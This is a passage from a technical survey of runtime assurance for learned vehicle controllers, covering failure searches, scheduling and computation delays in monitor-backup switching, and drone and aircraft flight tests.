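Three replays are especially useful. The first removes the delay between the monitor's decision and the backup's first effective command. The second makes the monitor switch earlier. The third uses the backup from the start. If the search included sensor errors, another replay should give the monitor the true values.

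| Result of the replays | Likely defect |
|---|---|
| Removing the delay prevents the failure | The delay is longer than the threshold allows for |
| True sensor values prevent it | The monitor does not allow for the real measurement error |
| Only removing both the delay and the sensor error prevents it | The two errors together use up the safety margin |
| Removing both does not help, but an earlier switch does | The threshold is too close to the edge, perhaps because the calculated recoverable region is too large |
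| Earlier switches fail, but the backup succeeds if it is in charge from the start | The handover itself is faulty, for example because the backup starts in the wrong mode |
| The backup fails from the start, although the starting state is in its claimed region | The backup is faulty or its claimed region is wrong |
| The backup fails from the start, and the starting state is outside its claimed region | The test began in a state that the design does not claim to handle |

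The worst run of the braking car gives these results:

| Replay | Brakes act at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.3 s | Impact at 7.3 m/s |
| No brake delay | 0.2 s | Impact at 4.5 m/s |
| True speed reading | 0.2 s | Impact at 4.5 m/s |
| Switch one check earlier | 0.2 s | Impact at 4.5 m/s |
| No brake delay and true speed reading | 0.1 s | Stops 1.0 m from the wall |
| Switch two checks earlier | 0.1 s | Stops 1.0 m from the wall |
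| Backup in charge from the start | 0 s | Stops 3.7 m from the wall |

The backup controller stops the car easily when it starts early enough. The delay and the speed error each make it start one period later, and the car still crashes if only one is corrected. An engineer who corrected them only one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

A second program should confirm a failure before anyone looks for its cause. In 2021, ARCH-COMP's organisers began to re-run the failures that participants reported. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues report in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021) that these checks uncovered configuration errors and differences in the calculations. In 2026, the validation tool rejected some inputs because their throttle values had been rounded up in a results file to 61.2 degrees, a limit they were not allowed to reach. The car's one-centimetre jump shows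 that rounding matters even more for a switch.

### The F-16 benchmark

In the best-known falsification task related to runtime assurance, a simulated F-16 has to avoid hitting the ground. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues published the model in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (2018). It has no connection to the code of the real F-16 ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS. After a short delay, the simulated aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up at 5 g until its nose is above the horizon.

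In the competition's version, the aircraft starts in a dive of 63 to 72 degrees, rolled 36 to 51 degrees. The tools vary only its starting roll, pitch and yaw, and they succeed if the aircraft hits the ground within 15 seconds.

The benchmark tests the backup but not the switch, because the recovery always begins after the same delay and no monitor decides when to start it. A crash therefore identifies a state from which this manoeuvre cannot recover, and finding many such states would help to map the recoverable region. Heidlauf and colleagues leave finding the region's full boundary across all 16 state variables as a further challenge, and note that a monitor could use this boundary to decide when to start the recovery.

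They also suggest test cases in which the model's aerodynamic coefficients are wrong by up to 55%. These cases test whether the backup still works when the real aircraft differs from its model, but the competition's F-16 task does not use them.

Reported results changed greatly between 2021 and 2026. In 2021, four tools were each given 50 trials of up to 300 simulations. One found a crash in seven trials, another in one trial, and two found none. A fifth tool, FalStar, is deterministic, so its developers ran it only once, and it found a crash after 69 simulations. In 2026, four methods reported a crash in all ten of their trials, which allowed up to 1,500 simulations each. The average number of simulations needed ranged from 46 to 389 across the methods.

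The larger budget cannot fully explain the improvement, because three of the four averages are below the old limit of 300. The 2026 validation tool did not support the F-16 model, so nobody had independently confirmed these crashes.

The same report shows that an unsuccessful search can be misleading. Part-X, a method that repeatedly divides the range of conditions into smaller regions, found no F-16 crash. It also estimates what share of all conditions leads to failure, and its 95% upper limit for the F-16 was zero, to the precision printed. The printed upper limit was also zero for a requirement on five cars following one another, even though Part-X had found failures in nine trials and the validator had confirmed them. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these estimates in depth, but the five-car result shows that a printed limit of zero does not prove that a switch is safe.

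### Boeing's taxiing network

Falsification can also show where a learned controller needs a backup. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues from Boeing and two University of California campuses tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet's neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-written controller steers along the centreline. The researchers searched for failures with the VerifAI toolkit, connected to the X-Plane flight simulator.

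The search varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, and it had to come within 1.5 metres of it in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. The researchers ran more than 4,000 randomly chosen simulations. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

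TaxiNet scored badly in the early morning and about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it. On clear afternoons, its performance varied strangely. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the camera's view shortly after noon. When they repeated the afternoon runs with shadows turned off in the simulator, the variation disappeared.

They used a similar replay to find the faulty part. When they gave the steering controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every failing run succeeded, so the estimates had caused all of the failures.

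Retraining on images from the same range of conditions raised the success rate to 82% and reduced runway departures to 3.9%. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions left the runway in 0.6% of runs, but it still could not handle the intersection.

These tests covered only the learned system, because this version of TaxiNet had no monitor or backup. A Boeing team in the same research programme also tried runtime monitoring in a flight simulator, according to *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

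### Building a monitor from simulated failures

If a network always fails at a runway intersection, a monitor can switch to the backup controller before the aircraft reaches it. NASA's SYSAI framework turns test results into such switching rules. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) applies SYSAI to a taxiing system with the same camera position and the same two estimates as TaxiNet.

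SYSAI builds a statistical model that predicts whether a run will be safe under given conditions. It picks new simulations close to the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs, where they are most informative. This saves a lot of time, because each simulated trip down the runway takes about three minutes. At that rate, the 1,500 runs allowed in ARCH-COMP would take about 75 hours.

In an analysis of two networks trained for the same task, one had a small bias when the aircraft was on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The switching rules encode such differences. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other can take over, and uses the verified backup only if neither network is good enough.

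Switching between networks could avoid many needless stops, but it is less well justified than switching to the verified backup, because the rules for where each network is safe come from a limited number of simulations. The monitor's rules would not cover a failure that never appeared in those simulations.

He and Schumann require that the switch neither bounce between controllers nor cause a sudden jolt, and their design can phase one controller out gradually. However, the SYSAI analysis examines the networks and the taxiing system, not how the finished switch behaves. A search that uses the number of switches as its score could test whether small changes near the boundary between two rules cause chattering.

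### Looking for likely failures

The searches above look for the lowest score, which may come from a very rare combination of conditions. In the braking car example, the worst run combines the longest delay with the largest speed error. If each occurred independently in one check out of a thousand, both would occur together in one check out of a million.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures. It chooses disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, and rewards sequences that cause a failure without improbable events. This could help engineers decide which late handovers between controllers to fix first.

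Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) write in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* that the method can miss very sparse failures and tends to find variations of failures it has already found. They propose first running many simulations that need little compute, then using the results to guide a smaller number of accurate ones. In preliminary tests in a simple grid world, this approach needed fewer accurate simulations.

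Their plan also includes a monitor that can switch a drone to a backup. They propose applying the search to the learned component before deployment and using the monitor to catch dangers that the search misses. The search does not target the switch itself, although their safety argument assumes that the monitor recognises each violation before it happens. Stress tests that include the monitor and backup in the simulation could check that assumption.

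### Recent tests of switching logic

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to search for failures in the switching logic itself. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in controlled environments, lists the validity of runtime monitors as an open problem. It calls for tests that inject violations and for records of when the monitor acted and how long it took to respond. In their research agenda, Zheng and colleagues propose using test results to set the thresholds in a Simplex system.

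*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), one of the closest recent experiments, compares several monitors for a simulated car. It varies the traffic and the route and injects faults, including delays so severe that the car can no longer complete its mission in time. The tests include the monitor and its fallback, but they sample conditions instead of using an optimiser to search for the worst handover.

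A monitor that evaluated the mission only by its current state switched to the fallback about 30 times on average, compared with about 3 times for one that predicted the vehicle's future safety. The two monitors protect different things, so the lower count alone does not make the second one better. Replaying each intervention with the fallback disabled would show how many were unnecessary.

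## Delays in scheduling and computation

A search over delays can show how late a backup controller can start and still prevent a crash. The actual delay depends on the computer and everything else running on it. Even a correct switching rule can fail if the backup runs late, the monitor takes too long to decide, or trusted software acts on bad data.

### SOTER's 34 crashes

SOTER, the drone framework with a proved switching rule, provides the clearest evidence of this problem. In Desai and colleagues' simulated tests, a drone flew about 1,505 kilometres between randomly chosen points over 104 hours. The backups took over 109 times and, by the researchers' account, avoided a potential failure each time. The drone also crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the backup did not run soon enough for the drone to recover.

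That is about one crash every three hours, or every 44 kilometres. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 successful takeovers, as the description suggests, the backup came too late in 34 of 143 cases, or 24%. If the 109 include the crashes, the share is 31%.

The conditions were mild, with no wind and stationary obstacles whose positions were given to the software in advance. Desai and colleagues do not report comparable flights without the backups, so the results do not show how many crashes the backups prevented.

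They nevertheless conclude that "safety is ensured without sacrificing the overall performance." The theorem guarantees safety only if the backup runs at least once within one decision period of the switch. The timers of an ordinary operating system did not ensure this, so the theorem does not support that conclusion for the system they tested. The drone's crashes contradict the conclusion without disproving the theorem.

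SOTER's formal model leaves out delays in scheduling and computation, since each program runs at exactly the times in its timetable and finishes instantly. SOTER's testing engine tries different orders in which the programs could run, but it only explores schedules that keep the programs' timing within set bounds. It would therefore not try a schedule in which the backup stalls for longer than those bounds allow.

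If the test flights used the periods in SOTER's sample code (60 milliseconds for the backup and 150 for the monitor) and the monitor ran on time, the backup had to be at least 90 milliseconds behind schedule before the guarantee failed. At its average speed of 4 metres per second, the drone covers 36 centimetres in that time.

### Would a real-time operating system help?

An ordinary operating system shares the processor among many programs and does not guarantee when any of them will run. A real-time operating system runs the most urgent program first and limits how long that program can wait. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time system could have prevented the crashes, but they left testing this to future work.

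In their paper on the later version of SOTER for the Robot Operating System, Shivakumar and colleagues describe the monitor's look-ahead as "near instantaneous", but they report no measured delays, crash counts or trials on a real-time operating system.

Better scheduling might not have prevented all 34 crashes. Desai and colleagues define the flight controller's safe set by position alone, so the monitor may sometimes have switched too late for even an immediate response to help. The researchers could have mistaken such a crash for a scheduling failure, because in both cases the monitor switches but the backup acts too late. Replaying the 34 crashes without the scheduling delay would show which ones a real-time system could prevent.

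The simulator may have caused some of the delays by competing with the controllers for processor time, if they all ran on the same computer. A real drone does not have to run a simulator, but its on-board computer is usually slower. The crash rate in this test therefore does not predict how often a real drone would crash.

### Having a command ready before the switch

A designer can also make the handover less dependent on scheduling. In SOTER, the backup keeps calculating commands while the learned controller is in control, but the framework discards them. If SOTER kept the latest command, the monitor could send it to the actuators at the moment of the switch. That command would normally be no more than 60 milliseconds old. Black-Box Simplex stores a sequence of commands that the monitor has already checked.

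Another option is to put a very simple controller in the same program as the monitor. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a model submarine that used this approach, a capsule that a pump raised and lowered in a water tank. Four redundant control systems each had an untrusted controller and a backup. The switching component also had its own safety controller, in case it lost contact with the others. That controller performed poorly, but the switching component could use it without waiting for a message from another program.

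### Starving the trusted controller

Even a real-time operating system may not protect a backup controller from a program that uses up a shared resource. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) tested this on a real quadcopter. They assumed an attacker had hidden malicious code in the untrusted controller's software to make the drone crash.

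The quadcopter carried a Raspberry Pi 3, a small four-core computer. Its untrusted controller was ordinary autopilot software, not a neural network. The researchers put it in a *container*, which restricts what a program can see and use, and gave the container one core. The trusted controller ran outside the container, on Linux with a real-time patch, and had priority over everything except the sensor drivers and the system's interrupts.

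In the first experiment, a program in the container repeatedly read or wrote a large array. The drone began to drift immediately and soon crashed. The attacking program never ran on the trusted controller's cores, but all four cores share main memory. Real-time priority determines which program gets the processor, but it does not stop a program on another core from slowing memory access for other programs.

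The attacking program was the only one in the container, so the trusted controller must already have been flying the drone. Switching could not have helped because no better controller was available.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the attack with MemGuard, a Linux add-on that counts each core's memory accesses and gives the core a budget for each short period. When a core uses up its budget, MemGuard blocks further accesses until the next period begins. This time the drone wobbled briefly and recovered.

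The switch did help in two other attacks. The monitor hands control to the trusted controller if the untrusted one sends nothing for too long, or if the drone's tilt or heading is too far from its intended value.

- **Flooding.** A program sent a stream of packets to the network port that receives the untrusted controller's commands. The drone flew in widening circles until the error in its tilt or heading triggered the switch, and it then became stable again.
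- **Shutting down the untrusted controller.** The commands stopped arriving in mid-flight. The monitor noticed the gap, switched, and the drone recovered.

These experiments show that each defence can work, but the paper presents only one flight for each condition. Chen and colleagues also don't derive the limit on tilt and heading from a recoverable region, so a faster or more violent disturbance might push the drone beyond recovery before the monitor switches.

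A neural network could cause the same slowdown as the first attack without any malicious code, because a large network has to read many numbers from memory each time it runs. Chen and colleagues mention that MemGuard has solved a problem of competing demands on DeepPicar, a small car steered by a neural network. A test of a Simplex system should therefore run the real network at full load on the real computer and measure how quickly the backup responds.

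Separating the programs also takes computing power. The four cores were idle 77–86% of the time with a virtual machine, a stronger form of separation that emulates a whole computer. They were idle 95–99% of the time with a container, almost the same as with neither.

### When the monitor is too slow

MemGuard and real-time scheduling can give the monitor the resources it needs, but the monitor may still be late if its own calculation is too long. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *RTAEval*, present a tool that measures this. An engineer supplies a switching rule and a scenario, and the tool records:

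- the average, shortest and longest time the rule takes to decide
- the vehicle's distance from unsafe states and from other vehicles
- the time until a collision if nobody changes course
- the share of time each controller is in charge, and the number of switches

The researchers compared two rules. One simulates a single future path and switches if that path enters an unsafe state, while the other computes a reachable set. The table gives the average time per decision. The simulation used 50-millisecond steps in all scenarios.

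| Scenario | Vehicles | One simulated path | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a leader | 1 | 0.07 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Car following a leader | 5 | 0.16 ms | 6.0 ms |
| Aircraft in two dimensions ("Dubins") | 1 | 5.0 ms | 37.1 ms |
| Aircraft in two dimensions ("Dubins") | 3 | 11.8 ms | 58.8 ms |
| Aircraft in two dimensions ("Dubins") | 10 | 49.8 ms | 114.1 ms |
| Aircraft avoiding the ground | 1 | 6.1 ms | 47.7 ms |
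| Aircraft avoiding the ground | 3 | 17.8 ms | 71.1 ms |

(The paper labels the last row as one vehicle, but the total running time fits three.)

The rule with the stronger guarantee was much slower. With three aircraft in two dimensions, it took longer on average than the 50 milliseconds between decisions, and with ten aircraft it took more than twice as long. The simpler rule averaged just under 50 milliseconds with ten aircraft, so some of its decisions probably took longer than that. A safety argument depends on the longest time, which RTAEval records but the published table omits.

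These times are for one aircraft's decision. With ten aircraft, the computer made ten decisions per step, which took 1.14 seconds in total, so simulating a 20-second flight took 462 seconds. If each aircraft had its own computer, the delay would be 114 milliseconds, but a single computer on the ground serving all ten would be about 23 times too slow.

Faster code would reduce these figures, since Miller and colleagues wrote RTAEval in Python for quick prototyping, and Python is usually much slower than the languages engineers use for flight software. The figures are mainly useful as a warning about how the amount of computation grows with the number of aircraft.

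### Why the simulator hides the delay

This lateness does not affect the simulated aircraft, because they do not move until the switching rule has finished, however long it takes. RTAEval records the time before and after running the rule, then passes the decision to the simulator, which simulates the next 50 milliseconds of flight.

The distances RTAEval records assume that the monitor decides instantly. If a decision takes 114 milliseconds on a real aircraft, the aircraft will have moved from the position on which the decision was based.

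Suppose the braking car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 metres per second, with the same limits on acceleration and braking. A monitor that checks every 50 milliseconds and decides instantly has to switch when the gap to the wall falls below 34.7 metres. If the gap at one check is just above that, then in a simulator that waits, the monitor switches at the next check and the car stops just short of the wall.

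Now suppose that each check takes 114 milliseconds and must finish before the next can begin. The first check leaves the network in control. The second begins after 114 milliseconds and triggers the switch after 228. By then the car has covered 4.6 metres, and it hits the wall at 7.6 metres per second.

To prevent this crash, the monitor would have to look 228 milliseconds ahead, which raises the threshold to 39.5 metres. But a longer look-ahead can take longer to compute, so engineers have to measure the computation time again after changing the look-ahead.

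Another solution is to set a deadline for the check and switch to the backup if the check has not finished in time, as in Black-Box Simplex. This keeps the car safe as long as the threshold allows for the deadline. With a 50-millisecond deadline, though, the slow rule above, which takes 59 milliseconds on average to decide, would probably leave the backup in control for much of the flight. Rules that can stop early and return a cautious answer, such as the real-time reachability method for small ellipsoids, suit a deadline better.

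A simulator can expose late decisions if its clock keeps running while the monitor calculates. In SOTER's test flights, programs ran on timers while the simulated drone kept moving, which is probably why the flights revealed crashes that a simulator like RTAEval's would have missed. A less demanding method is to time each decision and move the vehicle forward by that amount of time before applying the decision.

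Formal models can also omit delay. Crenshaw's dissertation includes a model of a dot that moves towards a wall 50 metres away at 1 metre per second and needs 3.5 metres to stop. The monitor checks once a second. At 46 metres it predicts that the dot could reach 47 by the next check, which would be too late to stop, so it switches and the dot stops at 49.5. The model assumes perfect measurements and commands that take effect immediately. With a delay of more than half a second, the dot would hit the wall, at about 0.4 metres per second if the delay were one second. Crenshaw acknowledges that the example is unrealistic and uses it only to compare modelling languages.

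### Trusted code that relies on untrusted data

A backup controller that runs on time can still fail if it uses a value that untrusted software has changed. Programs on the same computer often exchange data through shared memory, which is fast but lets one program overwrite a value while another is using it.

The learned controller might write a proposed command to shared memory, where the monitor checks it and finds it safe. The learned controller might then overwrite it with a new command before the program that drives the actuators reads it. The actuators would then carry out an unchecked command. The monitor can prevent this by copying the command into its own memory, checking the copy and sending that copy to the actuators.

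Kowshik, Rosu and Sha (2006), in *Static Analysis to Enforce Safe Value Flow in Embedded Control Systems*, built SafeFlow, a tool that reports every place where trusted code uses an untrusted value that no monitor has checked. It examines the trusted part of a program without running it. To use it, engineers add short notes to the code and follow some restrictions on how the code uses shared memory.

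In tests on three prototype control systems, SafeFlow found critical data that depended on untrusted values, but it also raised a few false alarms. According to Kowshik and colleagues, these dependencies can come from programming errors, accidental access to the wrong memory, or a mistaken belief that two programs will never use the same value at once. Timing errors of this last kind are hard to find by testing because they may appear only when the programs run in a particular order, whereas code analysis doesn't require that order to occur. SafeFlow only confirms that a check exists, so engineers still have to show that it is correct and fast enough.

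SOTER's switching table deserves this kind of scrutiny because all parts of the program can access it. The monitor switches controllers by changing an entry in the table that determines whether each controller's commands reach the actuators. If untrusted code runs in the same program, a stray write to the table could put the learned controller back in charge. Chen and colleagues reduce this risk by running the untrusted controller in a container, where it has no direct access to the sensors or motors and exchanges data with the trusted software only over a network connection.

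### When the position estimate is wrong

Untrusted data can also enter through the sensors. *The Simplex Reference Model* (Crenshaw, Gunter and colleagues, 2007) provides a way to look for this problem during design. Its model separates the physical system, the machine that controls it, the safety requirements, and the software's estimate of the physical system's state. Treating the estimate as a separate part makes the designer consider what happens if it is wrong, since the monitor and both controllers may all rely on it. The paper includes one case study, which shows how to use the model but not how often such faults occur.

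In her dissertation, Crenshaw gives example requirements for a car driving near a wall. The software must know the car's position to within 0.25 metres. The backup must keep the car at least 0.5 metres from the wall, and the untrusted controller may drive only while the car is at least 0.75 metres away. These figures leave no room for delay. A car that appears to be 0.75 metres from the wall may be only 0.5 metres away, so if it is moving towards the wall, it will break the 0.5-metre requirement before the backup can act.

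Crenshaw also points out that an early Simplex system for balancing a pendulum could not have handled a faulty or corrupt sensor. The monitor would have compared a false angle with a correct threshold.

She encountered a similar problem in a laboratory where a camera system tracked small cars. When she joined the project in 2004, the cars sometimes collided, and the software's estimates of their positions could be wrong. She redesigned the vision system along Simplex lines and added a confidence level to each position estimate. A car stopped if confidence in its position was too low. In her trials, the new system reported cars correctly at least 99% of the time.

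Stopping is a good response only if the system detects that its position estimate is uncertain. If it reports a wrong position with high confidence, the monitor receives no signal to switch to the backup. Even after a switch, a backup that uses the same position could steer into another car.

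## What flight tests and analyses of aircraft have found

A flight test exposes a runtime assurance system to real radios, batteries and computers, which simulations often simplify. To avoid endangering the aircraft, test teams often replace real hazards with virtual ones and keep a pilot ready to take over. Such flights can show that a switch works as designed, but they provide much less evidence of how it would perform in a real emergency.

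Engineers also analyse a design for hazards before anyone flies it. This can reveal problems too dangerous to test, but a hazard they foresee may never occur.

### NASA's drone flights

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 drone flights that NASA's Langley Research Center made between August 2021 and October 2023 to test automatic responses to hazards. Most flights used a modified eight-rotor drone. The untrusted controller was an off-the-shelf autopilot, not a neural network. NASA's software ran on separate computers and could command the autopilot to land immediately, fly to an assigned landing point or hover.

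For the first 61 flights, up to July 2022, the researchers disconnected NASA's computers from the autopilot. The software only logged the commands it would have given, which the researchers checked after each flight. This lets engineers look for wrong or needless switches without risking the aircraft. The US Air Force did something similar in Have Raider, a flight test of an autonomous wingman. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) reports that an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions recorded when it would have intervened, while a human safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

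Logging alone can't show whether a response works, because the aircraft never carries it out. In the other 54 flights, from July 2022, the autopilot executed the orders. The table shows what triggered each order.

| Hazard | Trigger | Order | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure levels of 6 satellites and 10 metres of position uncertainty | Land immediately | 1 |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight time left | Land immediately | 1 |
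| Leaving the permitted area | After a total power loss, the drone would fall across the boundary | Land immediately | 1 |
| Lost radio link to the pilot | Control pulse shorter than 950 microseconds | Fly to the assigned landing point | 2 |
| Nearby obstacle | Less than 50 feet (15.2 metres) away | Hover | 3 |
| Losing control above people | Depends on how likely a crash is and whether it would hurt anyone | None, assigned landing or immediate landing | Depends on the order |

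If several hazards occurred at once, the software gave the order with the highest priority.

The last row needs estimates of two probabilities. The first is that the drone will lose control, based on the wind and the condition of the autopilot and motors, and the second is that the resulting crash would injure or kill someone. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules from an earlier stage of the project. When the probability of losing control was between 10% and 50%, the software did nothing if the probability of a casualty was below 25%, ordered an assigned landing if it was between 25% and 75%, and ordered an immediate landing if it was higher.

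The 2022 design also accounted for missing data. If a monitor's input did not update in time, the software reported that it could no longer recommend a valid response to that hazard. Without this report, the system might have treated an old reading as evidence that the drone was still safe.

### Is 50 feet far enough?

The obstacle monitor compared the drone's position with a map of obstacles twice a second, and the risk assessment issued recommendations once a second. Depending on the relative timing of the two, up to 1.5 seconds could pass between the drone crossing the 50-foot threshold and the order to hover.

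A drone flying straight at a wall at 5 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in those 1.5 seconds, which leaves 7.7 metres for stopping. At 10 metres per second it covers 15 metres, which leaves only 24 centimetres. The threshold did not change with speed, so it was safe only at low enough speeds.

Position errors reduce the distance further. The navigation monitor's first warning level was 5 metres of uncertainty, and its failure level was 10. If the drone were 5 metres closer to the wall than estimated and moving at 5 metres per second, it would have 2.7 metres left. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it would need 4.2 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 2.9 metres per second.

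Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* traces ground-collision avoidance systems from F-16s to small drones and light aircraft. These systems can take speed into account because they predict escape paths. NASA's boundary monitor also took speed into account, because it calculated where the drone would fall if it lost all power.

### Two flights in detail

Ancel and colleagues describe two of the 54 flights step by step. In both, the drone followed a triangular route past virtual buildings and crowds.

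In flight F097, the software gave four orders. It told the autopilot to hover near two buildings, then to fly to the assigned landing point because of a crowd, and finally to land immediately because of a denser crowd. The drone was also too close to a building at the time of the last two orders, but the software correctly ignored the lower-priority recommendation to hover.

However, this priority order could create a new danger. The obstacle monitor recommends a hover because flying on is risky, but a drone heading for an assigned landing point keeps flying. The immediate landing would have taken the drone down between two buildings and into the crowd. A controlled descent may still be better than a crash from a greater height, but the test could not show whether it is, because the pilot took back control within seconds.

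The final order also did not test whether the software could respond in time. The pilot had temporarily cut the link between NASA's computers and the autopilot, and the recommendation to land was already pending when the pilot restored the link.

Flight F115 had seven events. NASA's software responded to six of them, and the autopilot's own failsafe responded to the other. Two events involved real problems instead of virtual ones:

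- **A weak telemetry signal.** The researchers expected an alert about a virtual building, but the drone's data link to the ground weakened first. The autopilot's failsafe began flying the drone to a landing point. The pilot told it to hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover.
- **A low battery.** NASA's software ordered an immediate landing. The pilot stopped the descent, flew the drone back towards its launch point and landed it there.

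The telemetry failure shows that two systems could change the flight mode independently. If the drone had come close to the virtual building a few seconds later, NASA's software might have ordered a hover while the failsafe was flying the drone home. Ancel and colleagues list coordinating such systems as a subject for further research, beginning with a system that detects and avoids other aircraft.

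The battery alert was correct, but the response was probably more drastic than necessary. The drone had enough charge to return, and an immediate landing in a city might put it on a busy road.

### What NASA did not test

After each switch, the pilot recovered the drone, guided it past the hazard and turned the automatic system back on. The tests were not intended to evaluate how the autopilot flew after a mode change, so they provide good evidence that the software issued the right commands but little evidence that following them would have kept the drone safe.

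The flights also provide no evidence about chattering, because the system was latched. It could return to its planned route only if the pilot gave permission with the throttle.

To avoid losing equipment, the researchers told the software that there was a constant wind of 8 metres per second, rather than damaging the motors or interfering with the autopilot. This raised the estimated probability of losing control to at least 10%. After that, only the virtual crowds determined whether the software ordered a landing. The experiment tested how the software used the estimate, but not whether it could detect that a drone was about to lose control.

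Another component checked each order before the autopilot received it. For example, it allowed a hover only if the autopilot reported healthy navigation. It never rejected an order in flight because the software generated only valid ones, but the researchers had tested its logic in the laboratory.

The greatest weakness was the lack of a separate backup controller. The same autopilot flew the planned route and carried out the emergency landings, so an order to land would not help if a fault prevented the autopilot from controlling the drone. Ancel and colleagues say that a full runtime assurance system would need an independent, high-assurance controller for this case.

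The virtual obstacles reportedly gave good results for verification but did not achieve full validation, so the flights could show that the software followed its design, but not that the design would be adequate in a real city.

Ancel and colleagues found no significant delays or errors on the two small computers they used, and the autopilot responded almost immediately and as expected "in almost all cases." They do not describe the exceptions or say how many there were. Even 54 perfect flights would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 5% of similar flights would go wrong.

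They add that engineers could build some of these monitors into the autopilot. A drone that flies among buildings, for example, might need an obstacle monitor there. But that monitor would not be independent of the autopilot, so a fault in the autopilot could disable the monitor too.

### Choosing between two avoidance plans

In 2021, Boeing demonstrated a neural network on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, at an airport in Washington state. The network plans a route around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes training it on about a million encounters in a simplified simulation.

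They report that connecting the network directly to the aircraft's controls was unreliable and caused oscillations, partly because the simulation did not match the aircraft's real motion. They therefore had the network plan a route of 20 points, 20 seconds apart, which the existing autopilot could follow. They also trained it with cautious limits. The simulated aircraft could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second, although the real one could manage 5.

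In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the network needs a safety layer.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the layer that Collins built. When an alert arrives, the network and a backup planner each propose a route. The monitoring software predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether each route would keep them far enough apart, and selects one. Osipychev and colleagues describe a further check during the manoeuvre. If the aircraft strays too far from its predicted path, the monitor can request a new plan or switch to a backup mode.

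Computation delays matter less here than in a system that chooses between steering commands many times a second, because the network plans 400 seconds of flight in less than 60 milliseconds. Inaccurate prediction is the bigger danger. The network was trained on the assumption that the other aircraft would not react or change course. At 80 metres per second, an aircraft flying one degree off its predicted direction is about 560 metres from its predicted position after 400 seconds.

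A shorter forecast is more accurate but can miss a conflict that happens after the forecast ends. Cofer lists a scenario in which the system replanned to extend its assessment horizon, the period over which it checks a plan. He does not explain why this was necessary, but replanning would let the monitor use new positions and check further ahead without relying on one long forecast.

Other scenarios included a moving storm and a network with an intentional defect. Cofer does not say which scenarios were flights and which were simulations, or how many runs there were. A planted defect can test whether the monitor is able to reject a bad plan. But the engineers choose the defect, so catching it does not show how often the monitor would catch an unexpected one.

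Collins and Boeing also found an unplanned defect in the network when they analysed it with Marabou, a program that checks a neural network's output for a whole range of inputs. The network always turned away, as intended, when both aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum allowed distance. A monitor would have to reject such a plan before the aircraft got that close.

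### Monitoring an aircraft on the ground

Collins had earlier demonstrated its runtime assurance for camera-guided aircraft taxiing on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, a website on research supported by the US defence research agency DARPA.

The monitoring system has three ways to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline. The preferred one uses velocity measurements from GPS. If GPS is unavailable or less accurate, the system uses conventional image processing to find the line. As a last resort, it calculates the position from the aircraft's measured acceleration.

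That last estimate quickly becomes unreliable. If a sensor reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the estimated position is wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 4.5 metres after 30. The system therefore starts the calculation from the best recent GPS or camera estimate.

The monitors check the aircraft's present position and predict where it would stop if it braked, so the system can slow or halt the aircraft before it leaves the runway. Cofer tested this with networks trained on too narrow a range of lighting. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases. Cofer reports that it kept the aircraft safe but does not give the number of runs.

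A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. If it does, the system can recover from a temporary slowdown or halt, because the resemblance is evidence that the network is reliable again. A check of the aircraft's position alone would not provide that evidence. However, the network can still make a wrong estimate from an image that resembles its training data. Boeing's taxiing network, for example, failed at a runway intersection even after retraining.

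### Hazards foreseen in a formation flight

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a proposed flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. The hazards they describe come from studying the design and interviewing people with relevant experience, not from flights.

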